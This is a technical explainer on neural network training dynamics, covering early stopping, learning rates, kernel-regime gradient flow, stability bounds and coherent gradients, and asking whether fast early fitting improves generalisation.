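# Strong early pull toward correct labels in training, and whether it improves generalisation

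## How training moves a network's predictions toward its labels

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into a prediction such as "cat". Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps so that the network's predictions on a set of examples move toward those examples' labels. Some researchers hold that a network makes fewer mistakes on new examples if its predictions move strongly toward the correct labels early in training. Most of the support comes from work on stopping training early and on starting with a large learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The learning-rate work is hard to reconcile with the claim, because a large initial rate usually makes a network fit its training data more slowly at first.

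### One step of gradient descent

A simple example is a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input x by w and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The label is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and the training set contains a cat with x = 1 and a dog with x = −2. If w starts at −0.5, the outputs are −0.5 for the cat and +1 for the dog, so both answers are wrong.

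Training needs a smooth measure of how wrong they are. Half the squared difference between output and label will do: 1.125 for the cat and 2 for the dog, about 1.56 on average. That average is the training loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w goes up. For each example it equals (output − label) × input, which gives −1.5 for the cat, −4 for the dog and −2.75 on average. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the gradient, by an amount that the learning rate η scales:

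new w = w − η × gradient

With η = 0.2, the weight moves from −0.5 to 0.05. The outputs become 0.05 and −0.1, which both have the correct sign, and the loss drops to 0.43. With η = 0.1, the weight only reaches −0.225, and both outputs still have the wrong sign. Training a real network updates millions of weights at once in the same way.

The training error, the share of training examples that the network answers wrongly, fell from 100% to zero in that one step, while the training loss stayed well above its minimum of 0.05, which is at w = 0.6. The minimum is above zero because one weight cannot hit both labels exactly. Further steps will keep moving w even though no wrong answers remain. The gap between error and loss is larger with the losses that people normally use for classification. For example, the logistic loss on an example with label +1 is log(1 + e^(−output)), which is 0.64 for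 an output of 0.1 and 0.007 for an output of 5. Both outputs count as correct, so the loss can keep falling long after the error has reached zero.

Interpolation means fitting every training label, including any wrong ones, but definitions differ on which quantity must reach zero. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) requires zero squared loss in its mathematical analysis, which is stricter than requiring zero error.

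### Mini-batches, noise and the size of steps

Computing the gradient over a whole training set is slow, so each step usually uses a small random sample (a mini-batch). This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one full pass through the data (see the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026). With 50,000 images in batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps.

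A mini-batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient. In the cat-and-dog example with η = 0.2, a batch of just the cat moves w from −0.5 to −0.2, and one of just the dog moves it to 0.3. Both steps go in the right direction but have the wrong length. If single-example gradients have variance σ², the average of B independent ones has variance σ²/B, a result that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets as an exercise. Increasing the batch size from one to a hundred therefore cuts the typical error by a factor of ten.

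This noise persists at the minimum of the loss. At w = 0.6 the average gradient is zero, but the cat alone gives −0.4 and the dog alone gives +0.4, so single-example steps keep moving w by 0.08 in either direction. Dropping η from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces these moves to 0.008. Lowering the learning rate partway through training is called annealing, and the textbook reason for it is that big steps make coarse progress early and small ones refine the result. Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, describe the common practice as starting high and annealing once the fit to the training data plateaus. The noise can also be useful. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that small or moderate batches can beat very large ones on test data even when the large batches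 reach a lower training loss.

η also has a ceiling. In the toy example, each step multiplies the distance between w and 0.6 by (1 − 2.5η), where 2.5 is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as w changes. At η = 0.2 the distance halves, and at η = 0.4 w reaches 0.6 in a single step. At η = 0.7 w overshoots and ends up three quarters as far away on the other side. Above the ceiling of 0.8, which is 2 divided by the curvature, w gets further from 0.6 with every step.

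With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction, and the direction with the largest curvature sets the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) calls this largest curvature sharpness. It is the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Unlike the toy loss, a network's loss has a curvature that changes as the weights move. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset at every step, sharpness tended to rise to about 2/η and stay near it, while the loss kept falling unevenly. They named this state the edge of stability.

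Mini-batch training complicates the measurement, since each batch has its own loss surface. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) therefore also tracks "batch sharpness", the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that loss's gradient, averaged over batches. Many papers connect low sharpness with good generalisation, but Cohen and colleagues say in a footnote that they claim no such connection for the quantity they measure.

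### New examples, and when to stop

Generalisation is performance on examples outside the training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definitions: a classifier's true risk is the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn new example, and its generalisation gap is the absolute difference between true risk and training error. A small gap doesn't show that a classifier is good, because one that guesses at random has almost no gap. The claim about early training concerns the true risk, which researchers estimate as the error on a held-out test set.

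Early stopping uses held-out data to decide when to end training. In the basic version, one sets aside perhaps a third of the labelled examples as a validation set, trains on the rest, and checks the validation error every few epochs. When the error rises, one stops and keeps the weights from the previous check. Because validation error fluctuates, people often wait for several bad checks in a row before stopping. Theoretical work uses an ideal stopping time instead. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová define it as the time when test error is lowest over the whole run, and they allow it to be infinite, in which case stopping early never helps.

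The usual argument for stopping training early concerns wrong labels. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, describe test error that first falls and then rises, which is commonly explained by networks fitting the clean pattern before the noise. If that explanation is right, it shows that the late part of training did harm, but not that a stronger pull in the early part would have done more good. A good deal of confusion about early stopping comes from conflating these two claims.

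### Networks can fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested the assumption that a network which reaches zero training error must have learned something real about its task. They replaced the training labels with random ones, mainly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and kept the images and training settings the same. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training, so the network could learn nothing that would carry over to new images.

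An Inception network, a convolutional image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy whether it was trained on true labels or random ones. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones; guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception model fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

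So a network with zero training error can be a very good classifier or a useless one, and the same network trained in the same way can end up as either. This is a problem for classical theory, which bounds the generalisation gap by limiting how flexible a class of models is. If the class can fit any labels, the bound is true but too loose to be useful. The later republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, concludes that whatever makes networks easy to optimise cannot be the same as what makes them generalise.

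Zhang and colleagues also found that the loss took longer to start falling with random labels, and that the more labels they corrupted, the longer the network took to converge. The end of training looked the same in each case, but the path there differed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict generalisation from the path. But the runs differed in their labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether pushing a network harder toward one fixed set of labels would make it generalise better.

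### What "early pull" could mean

Other evidence had also drawn attention to the first few epochs. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists changes that researchers had already found there, such as the emergence of sparse subnetworks that can train well by themselves. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) reports that the trace of the Fisher information matrix, recorded in epochs 2 to 7, predicted the best test accuracy a run would reach, even though most runs reached about 99% training accuracy or more. This trace is roughly the average squared size of the gradient when the labels come from the network's own predictions.

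The hypothesis is that moving a network's predictions more strongly toward the correct labels early in training improves its final performance. This is a stronger claim than saying that the early phase matters. "Early pull" is a working phrase for how strongly the first part of training moves the predictions toward the training labels. It has no standard measure, and researchers have measured at least four quantities that it could refer to.

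The most literal measure of this early pull is how fast the training loss falls at first. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, measure training speed by adding up the losses over training, so a network that learns quickly has a small area under its loss curve. They also give a reason to expect speed and generalisation to go together. If a step computed from one mini-batch also lowers the loss on the rest of the training data, the loss falls quickly, and such a step may well lower the loss on new examples too. However, the sum covers the whole run, so a slow finish can cancel out a quick start.

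Other researchers vary the size of the steps, usually through η, but in many optimisers step size also depends on momentum. Momentum carries a fraction β of the previous update into the next one, and in its usual form it multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β), which is ten for β = 0.9. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained one network with ten optimisers and found that the loss and sharpness curves nearly coincided over a wide range when plotted against this effective rate. Large steps can also help in more than one way, and *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) distinguishes the use of fresh examples, gradient noise, a reweighting of the directions in which the data vary, adaptation to curvature, and selection among solutions.

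When some labels are wrong, it matters how the pull divides between right and wrong ones. The toy example can include a second cat with x = 1, mislabelled "dog". At w = −0.5, the two correct examples then push w up with a combined gradient of 5.5 and the mislabelled one pushes it down with 0.5, a ratio of eleven to one. The ratio depends on the starting point, and from w = 0 it would be only three to one. Training settles at w = 1/3, where the two pushes are equal. A single loss curve doesn't show this division, so experimenters have to track the groups separately. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs plus 1,400 photographs of automobiles with random labels, then recorded the error on new cats and dogs and the share of automobiles the network had not yet fitted.

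The last quantity is how much the network's features, the values its inner layers compute, change during training. At one extreme, the kernel regime, the features barely change and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, control the strength of feature learning by multiplying the network's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c. A smaller c means stronger feature learning, because the inner layers have to change more before the output reaches a normal size.

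These quantities can move in opposite directions. In the toy example, one step at η = 0.7 moves the weight three and a half times as far as one step at η = 0.2, but leaves a higher loss, 0.90 rather than 0.43. Strong feature learning can also be slow to reduce the loss, as in the networks that Yeom and colleagues analyse, where the early phase mostly turns the neurons toward particular directions and the loss hardly drops. A result about one quantity therefore does not establish a result about another, so it matters which one each study measured.

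*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) shows that, in these simplified networks, starting with large weights makes the loss fall quickly early on but leads to poor generalisation. Starting with small weights gives slower convergence, more feature learning and, when only a few inputs matter, better generalisation. This comparison counts against the hypothesis that a strong early pull improves generalisation if the pull is measured by speed, but supports it if the pull is measured by feature change.

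## Mathematical models of early fitting

In the kernel regime, where a network's features barely change, an exact formula describes how training proceeds. The formula gives the order in which the network fits different parts of the labels, so one can work out whether a stronger pull toward the correct labels changes that order.

### Gradient flow on fixed features

Suppose that the prediction for training example i is f_i = x_i · w, the dot product of a fixed list of features x_i with the weights w. For the loss ½ Σ (y_i − f_i)², where y_i is the label, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction Σ (y_j − f_j) x_j. If the steps are very small, training is close to a continuous motion known as gradient flow, in which the time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

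dw/dt = Σ_j (y_j − f_j) x_j

Taking the dot product of both sides with x_i gives the speed at which one prediction moves:

df_i/dt = Σ_j K_ij (y_j − f_j), with K_ij = x_i · x_j

The training predictions f change together according to df/dt = K(y − f), where y is the vector of labels and the kernel matrix K holds the similarity of every pair of training examples. An error on example j moves the prediction for example i in proportion to their similarity.

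K has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Each is a pattern across the training examples that K only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. Along an eigenvector, the remaining error v = y − f obeys dv/dt = −λv, so it shrinks as exp(−λt). If the predictions start at zero, then by time t the model has fitted the fraction

1 − exp(−λt)

of the part of the labels that lies along that eigenvector. What happens along one eigenvector doesn't affect the others. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, write the solution in this form and show that ordinary gradient descent stays close to it when the steps are small enough.

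In the cat-and-dog example, K has the rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4), and its eigenvalues are 5 and 0. Training never fits the part of the labels along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, so the loss could not go below 0.05.

In another example, the true pattern lies along an eigenvector with λ = 1 and the label noise along one with λ = 0.01, and both have size 1. At t = 5 the model has fitted 99% of the pattern and 5% of the noise. At t = 500 it has fitted nearly all of both. The squared distance between the predictions and the true pattern starts at 1, falls to 0.002 near t = 4 and rises to 0.99 by t = 500, so the fully trained model is about as far from the true pattern as the untrained one.

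Doubling a small learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the steps needed to reach t = 5 from 50 to 25, and to reach t = 500 from 5,000 to 2,500. The model passes through the same predictions in half the steps, so the best of them is no better. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant has the same kind of effect, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note for the kernels they study. In this model, the ratio of the pulls, here 100 to 1, affects how good the best predictions are, while the pulls' overall strength only changes how long training takes.

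Under gradient flow, which approximates training with a small learning rate, doubling the learning rate η doubles the speed of every weight at every point, so the weights follow the same path twice as fast. This holds for any network, even one whose features change during training. If a large learning rate improves generalisation, the cause must be something that gradient flow leaves out, such as mini-batch noise or steps too large to follow the path.

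Long steps can improve or worsen the ratio. With η = 1 in the example above, a single step fits the whole pattern and 1% of the noise, a cleaner separation than gradient flow ever reaches. With η = 1.9, just under the ceiling of 2, each step overshoots the pattern, reversing the sign of the error and shrinking it by only 10%. It takes 44 steps to bring that error under 1%, and by then the model has fitted 57% of the noise. These figures assume a fixed curvature. In a real network, a step above the ceiling can cause a catapult, in which the loss rises sharply and then falls in a flatter region.

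The example also assumes that the pattern lies along the eigenvector with the large eigenvalue. If the two eigenvalues were swapped, the model at t = 5 would have fitted 99% of the noise and 5% of the pattern, and stopping there would be a mistake. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) make the usual assumption explicit in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*. They treat the few large eigenvalues as informative and the many small ones as nuisance, and use the split to estimate a stopping time without any training. Unlike the noise in the example, random wrong labels have no preferred direction, so they spread evenly over all the eigenvectors. The model therefore fits some of the noise as fast as it fits the pattern, and no stopping time can prevent this.

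### The best time to stop

So far the errors are errors at the training inputs. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the error on new inputs for a linear model that learns from a "teacher", another linear model with random weights whose outputs carry some noise. If the learner's weights start at zero, each eigenvalue λ contributes

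S exp(−2λt) + (N/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))²

to the test error, where S is the variance of the teacher's weights and N the variance of the noise. The first term is signal that the model has yet to learn, and it falls with time. The second is noise that the model has already absorbed, and it rises. Because of the division by λ, a direction with λ = 0.01 ends up adding 100 times as much error from noise as one with λ = 1. The weak directions are also the slowest to learn, so stopping early keeps most of that error out.

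Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping time for a single direction, t = (1/λ) ln(1 + λS/N). For S/N = 100 this is 4.6 when λ = 1 and 69 when λ = 0.01. A training run has only one stopping time, which can't be best for both directions. At t = 4.6 the model has learned less than 5% of the signal in the weak direction (λ = 0.01), but the best amount is 50%.

Advani and Saxe also found that early stopping matters less in very large models. Training doesn't change the weights along directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the model can't fit noise there. If the weights far outnumber the examples, the remaining eigenvalues are well above zero. Long training is most harmful when a model has about as many weights as examples, because many eigenvalues are then tiny but not zero. In their simulations of nonlinear networks, long training also did the most damage at intermediate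 sizes, and making the network either smaller or larger reduced the damage.

### Early stopping as ridge regression

Ridge regression deals with noise in a different way. It minimises the training loss plus a penalty, of strength α, on the sum of the squared weights. Its solution fits the fraction λ/(λ + α) of the labels along each eigenvector, so a larger penalty leaves more of the small-eigenvalue parts unfitted. A shorter training time has much the same effect, and the two are roughly equivalent when α = 1/t:

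| | Pattern fitted (λ = 1) | Noise fitted (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow until t = 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| Ridge with penalty 0.2 | 83.3% | 4.8% |
| Gradient flow until t = 500 | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Ridge with penalty 0.002 | 99.8% | 83.3% |

The match is good for directions that training has barely started to fit and poor for the others. Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow stopped at time t is the same as ridge regression with a separate penalty of λ/(exp(λt) − 1) for each direction. At t = 5, the penalty is 0.195 for the noise, close to 1/t, but only 0.007 for the pattern.

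*Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (Jolakoski, 2026) explains the difference between ridge and gradient flow using the known identity that the ridge solution is the average of many gradient-flow runs whose random stopping times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. With α = 0.2 the mean stopping time is 5, but many runs stop much sooner, before they have learned the pattern, which lowers the average fit to 83%. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) notes that repeating ridge can also lead to gradient flow. Applying ridge k times with penalty k/t, each time to the error left by the previous round, fits 92% of the pattern for k = 2 and 97% for k = 5 at t = 5, and approaches the 99.3% of gradient flow as k grows.

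Ali and colleagues proved that, for any features, the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t, where risk means the squared error of the estimated weights. For predictions on new inputs, they could prove the bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. When the stopping time and the penalty are both tuned optimally, the ratio of gradient flow's risk to ridge's is between 1 and 1.22, again on average.

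*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) shows that the ratio can't be exactly 1 when the true weights have no preferred direction, because gradient descent without a penalty doesn't reach the error of tuned ridge at any stopping time, except in degenerate cases. At its own best stopping time, each direction has learned the fraction λ/(λ + N/S), which is the ridge formula with penalty N/S. Ridge therefore gives every direction its best amount at once, which a single stopping time can't do. Stark and Steinberger also found that adding the right penalty to gradient descent makes the test error fall steadily, so early stopping becomes unnecessary. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map which kernels benefit from early stopping in classification with random labels, and similarly find that a tuned penalty beats the best stopping time for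 all of them.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the true weights have no preferred direction. It shows that the risk of well-stopped gradient descent is then always at most a constant factor times that of ridge, while on some problems ridge is worse by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples n. This happens when the true weights concentrate on the large eigenvalues, because ridge keeps shrinking the strong directions, as in the 83% above, while gradient flow fits them almost completely. For one family of problems with a strongly concentrated signal and eigenvalues that fall off as 1/i², the error of ridge shrinks no faster than n^(−0.8) and that of gradient descent shrinks as n^(−0.89). Ignoring constants, that is a factor of about three at a million examples. This is compatible with the earlier result,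 since ridge can have lower risk by a modest constant factor when the signal is spread out, and early stopping can have lower risk by a factor that grows with n when it is concentrated.

Wu and colleagues also constructed a problem on which gradient descent does poorly whenever it is stopped. The problem has one strong direction that carries the whole signal and at least n² very weak ones. The weak directions absorb part of the labels, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty of about 1/n that no amount of training removes. The error of gradient descent shrinks no faster than n^(−0.2), which is about 0.16 for 10,000 examples, again ignoring constants. A single pass of SGD, which uses a fresh example at each step, has a much smaller error of about (log n)/n, or 0.001.

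For logistic loss, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that the weights along the gradient-descent and ridge paths differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. In the worst case, the distance between the two paths still grows without limit. The case for early stopping is stronger than with squared loss. On a broad class of problems with more weights than examples, a well-stopped model needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while a model that fits every label needs exponentially many.

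### When the features change

All the formulas above assume that K is fixed. For a neural network trained with squared loss, one can still write df/dt = K(y − f), where K_ij is now the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs on examples i and j with respect to the weights. These gradients depend on the weights, so K changes during training. In the kernel regime, K barely changes. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out that their kernel dynamics also describe very wide networks in their linearised form, where each weight needs to change only a little to fit the data. In feature learning, K changes substantially and comes to reflect the task.

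A network with two weights, a and b, can learn features or learn almost none, depending on its starting weights. Suppose its output is a × b minus the starting value of a × b, and it trains on a single input of 1 with label 1. The kernel is a² + b². If both weights start at 10, fitting the label moves them to about 10.05, and the kernel grows from 200 to 202. If both start at 0.1, they move to about 1.005, and the kernel grows about a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.02. The network with the larger starting weights has an initial pull toward the label 10,000 times as strong, and it learns almost no features.

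Feature learning can also change the ratio of the pulls when there is more than one input. Suppose a network has output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the label depends on them with strengths 1 and 0.1. In the kernel regime the two eigenvalues are equal, so when the model has learned half of the first effect, it has also learned half of the second, reaching 0.05. If feature learning occurs and all four weights start at 0.1, the starting kernel still has equal eigenvalues, but each product grows at a rate that depends on its own size and on how much of its effect is still missing. When the first product has grown from 0.01 to 0.5, the second has grown only from 0.01 to 0.015.

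This is useful if the weak effect is noise and harmful if it is a real but subtle pattern. It also explains why small starting weights did better in the diagonal networks described earlier when only a few inputs mattered. But the early pull toward the labels is weak in a network with small starting weights, because the kernel has to grow before the loss falls much.

### Stability and the length of training

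Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, also link short training to good generalisation, but without using a kernel. They asked how much the result of SGD depends on any single training example. They call a training method ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any possible example by at most ε. The expected gap between training loss and loss on new examples is then also at most ε. Intuitively, a model that has memorised an example would do noticeably worse on it if it had been trained without that example.

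They proved a simple bound for convex losses, which curve upward everywhere like a bowl. Linear models have convex losses and networks with several layers generally don't. If no gradient is longer than L and no step is larger than 2 divided by the greatest curvature, then after T steps

ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

The proof compares two runs of SGD that use the same random order on datasets that differ in one example. At each step, SGD has a 1/n chance of picking the differing example. If it does, each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance between their weights grows by at most 2ηL. Otherwise, both runs take a step on the same loss, which can't push their weights further apart because the loss is convex and the step size is under the ceiling. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so adding up the steps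 and multiplying by L gives the bound.

For example, with L = 1, n = 50,000, η = 0.01 and one example per step, the step sizes add up to 500 after one epoch and the bound is 0.02. The bound is 0.2 after ten epochs and 2 after a hundred, and a bound of 2 is uninformative if the loss lies between 0 and 1.

The sum of the step sizes equals the time t in gradient flow. Doubling η to 0.02 for the same number of steps doubles the bound to 0.04. If the larger rate allows training to stop after half as many steps, the bound only returns to 0.02. The bound therefore supports short training but gives no reason to prefer a large learning rate. It does help if the model makes more progress in fitting per unit of t because of its architecture or its data.

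A small gap alone doesn't make a model good, so Hardt and colleagues add a second term for how far training is from the minimum, which shrinks as the step sizes add up. With no noise and every constant set to 1, the total in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) is 2s/n + 1/s, where s is the sum of the step sizes. For n = 50,000, the total is smallest at s = 158, about a third of an epoch at η = 0.01, where it is 0.013. At s = 500 it is 0.022.

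For networks the loss is not convex, and the bound is weaker. Hardt and colleagues assume that the step at time t is at most c/t for some constant c, and they get a bound on the gap that grows roughly as T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n, where β is the greatest curvature. The bound grows as the square root of T when βc = 1 and as T^0.9 when βc = 9, so larger steps make it worse here as well. The proof does give one reason to start with large steps and anneal. The two runs are identical until SGD first samples the differing example, usually well into the first epoch, when the steps have already shrunk. Large steps at the very beginning do little harm because there is not yet any difference for them to magnify. Consistent with this, in experiments on ImageNet, swapping in a different example at the start of each epoch drove the weights of the two runs much further apart than swapping it in at the end.

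The paper also reports experiments on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with various constant step sizes and no other regularisation. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. That fits the bound, but a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better network, because a run with smaller steps also fits less of the training data in the same number of epochs. The distance between the weights of paired runs grew much more slowly than the theoretical upper limit, so the bounds are pessimistic for real networks.

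A deeper problem with using these bounds to explain generalisation is that L, β, n and the step sizes don't depend on whether the labels are right. The same bound therefore has to cover both the true-label and the random-label runs of Zhang and colleagues. It must be at least as large as the 90-percentage-point gap in the random-label run, so it can't explain why the gap was much smaller in the true-label run.

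Hardt and colleagues suggest that one could choose the model that reaches a low training error soonest. They caution that their theorem gives only an upper bound, so justifying this method would also require knowing that slow models generalise worse.

### Coherent gradients

What is missing from uniform stability is the data. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposes that training is stable when the examples agree with each other. The argument has four steps:

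1. Similar examples have similar gradients.
2. The total gradient is a sum over examples, so it is strongest in directions where many examples agree.
3. Weights change in proportion to the gradient, so they change fastest in those directions.
4. Early changes to the network therefore tend to be ones that help many examples at once.

Suppose that the model's answers on examples a and b can each be improved in two equally good ways, one that helps both examples and one that helps only that example. The total gradient is then g_a + g_b + 2g_shared, so it is twice as large along the shared direction as along each private one. Removing one example would eliminate a direction that only that example supports, but would hardly change a direction that many examples support. Directions with broad support therefore meet the requirement of stability, and a change along them should also help on new examples.

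*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model of six weights and four training examples. Each example has a private feature, and all four share one feature that predicts the label. The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared weight as on each private weight. Training ends with the shared weight at 0.8 and the private weights at 0.2, and the model predicts −0.8 for a fifth example whose label is −1. Without the shared feature, the model still fits all four training examples but predicts 0 for the fifth.

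In kernel terms, the labels lie along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 5 when the shared feature is present, and every eigenvalue is 1 without it, so agreement between examples makes an eigenvalue large. If the label of the fourth example is flipped, the model gives that example the answer implied by the other three until about t = 0.3, then begins to fit the wrong label, mostly through the private weight. The shared weight ends at 0.4. The answer for the fifth example keeps the correct sign throughout, although it is less confident.

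Chatterjee tested the hypothesis on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. He trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units five times, with the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples shuffled. Every run eventually fitted all of its labels. As predicted, the runs with more noise learned more slowly, and within each noisy run the network learned the correctly labelled examples before the mislabelled ones. He then estimated how much each group contributed to the fall in the loss at each step. With 25% and 50% noise, the correctly labelled examples contributed more at first, but after a few steps the mislabelled ones did. When he assigned examples to the two groups at random, this switch disappeared.

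The result at 75% noise was weaker. Mislabelled examples so heavily outnumbered correctly labelled ones that they contributed more in total from the start. Chatterjee therefore compared the average contribution per example over the first ten steps, and described the differences as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". The estimates used a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights, in a small network on an easy task.

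A more direct test is to weaken the gradient directions that only a few examples support and see whether the network memorises less. In the six-weight model, this can be done by replacing the average of the four gradients with their median, weight by weight. Each private weight then has a median gradient of zero, because three of the four examples don't use it. Only the shared weight changes, and the model gets the fifth example exactly right. Without the shared feature, every median is zero and the model learns nothing. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that robust averages of this kind reduce memorisation and improve generalisation in real networks. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the method changes the proposed cause without changing the data. They also define a measure of how well the gradients align, and find that its values differ greatly between real and random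 labels in several common image networks.

Most objections concern how much the theory explains. Whether two examples count as similar depends on the network's current weights, so one can't say in advance which examples will reinforce each other, and Chatterjee concedes that this makes a direct test difficult. The label-noise results would also follow from the kernel formulas alone. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that no guarantee can hold for every dataset, and their theory concerns the gap between training and test loss rather than the test loss. It also doesn't imply that a stronger overall pull would help, since a larger learning rate scales the shared and private directions equally.

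Training examples can also agree on a misleading feature. If nearly all the cats in a training set are on sofas, the gradients for "sofa" reinforce each other as well as those for "whiskers" do, and the network will learn the sofa early and strongly. Training is stable, because replacing one photograph would change very little. The network will do well on new photographs from the same source but fail on a cat in a garden.

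## Do networks that fit faster generalise better?

If a strong early pull helps generalisation, networks that fit their training data quickly might do better on new examples. Several groups have tested this by training many networks and comparing their speed with their test performance. The networks usually differ in architecture, training settings or data, any of which could affect both speed and test performance. Some studies measure speed by counting training steps, and others by counting the examples a model needs before it predicts the next one well.

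### Speed and the marginal likelihood

The theoretical case for speed comes from Lyle and colleagues, who start from Bayesian model selection. A Bayesian model has a prior, which is a probability distribution over its weights before training. Its marginal likelihood is the probability of getting the training labels from weights drawn at random from that prior. By the ordinary rules of probability, it factorises as

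P(D) = P(D₁) × P(D₂ | D₁) × P(D₃ | D₁, D₂) × …

where D₁, D₂ and so on are the labelled examples in order. Minus the logarithm of each factor is the model's loss on one example after learning only from the earlier ones. A model therefore has a high marginal likelihood if the sum of these losses is small, which happens if it needs few examples to predict well.

Here are three invented models and four examples:

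| Model | Probability given to each correct label in turn | Sum of losses | Sum over the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6, 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| Slow | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 2.25 | 0.87 |
| Late | 0.1, 0.4, 0.95, 0.99 | 3.28 | 0.06 |

The quick model has a marginal likelihood of e^(−1.06), or 0.35, against 0.11 for the slow one.

Lyle and colleagues show how to estimate this sum for linear models with gradient descent. For each i, they draw starting weights from the prior, train to convergence on the first i − 1 examples, and record the squared loss on example i. They then add up these losses over all i. The negative of this total, plus a constant, is on average a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound is loose by the information that each new example adds about the weights, and averaging the predictions of several trained copies tightens it. The same procedure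 works for infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime.

In ordinary training, by contrast, a network passes over the same examples many times, so from the second epoch on, the loss on a mini-batch no longer tests predictions on unseen data. Lyle and colleagues conjecture that the sum of mini-batch losses over an SGD run still predicts generalisation. They tested this with small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, varying the number of layers, the units per layer and the filter size. Averaged over ten runs, a smaller sum correlated strongly with a lower test loss. When they trained a weighted combination of the networks, the ones with lower test loss also got larger weights. They call this evidence preliminary. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), reports the same correlation as a useful way to rank models.

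On MNIST, Lyle and colleagues compared an infinitely wide fully connected network with a convolutional one, which applies the same filters across the whole image. The convolutional network had much smaller losses on new images from the start, and its losses shrank as it saw more images. This suggests that the correlation could arise without a strong pull as such, because an architecture that suits images needs fewer examples to learn from them and also makes better predictions at the end.

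### Early losses can mislead

The late model in the table has the lowest marginal likelihood of the three, about 0.04, but makes the best predictions by the third example. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) base their objection on this kind of mismatch in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data are under the prior, while generalisation depends on the model after training. A prior spread over many possible solutions makes the first few predictions poor. If the data quickly rule out the bad solutions, the trained model can still be excellent, but the marginal likelihood will always include the early losses.

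A model can also learn fast and generalise badly. Suppose a prior puts nearly all its probability on one solution that overfits the training set. The model then predicts every training label well from the first example and has a high marginal likelihood, so by this definition it learns about as fast as possible. It still does badly on new data.

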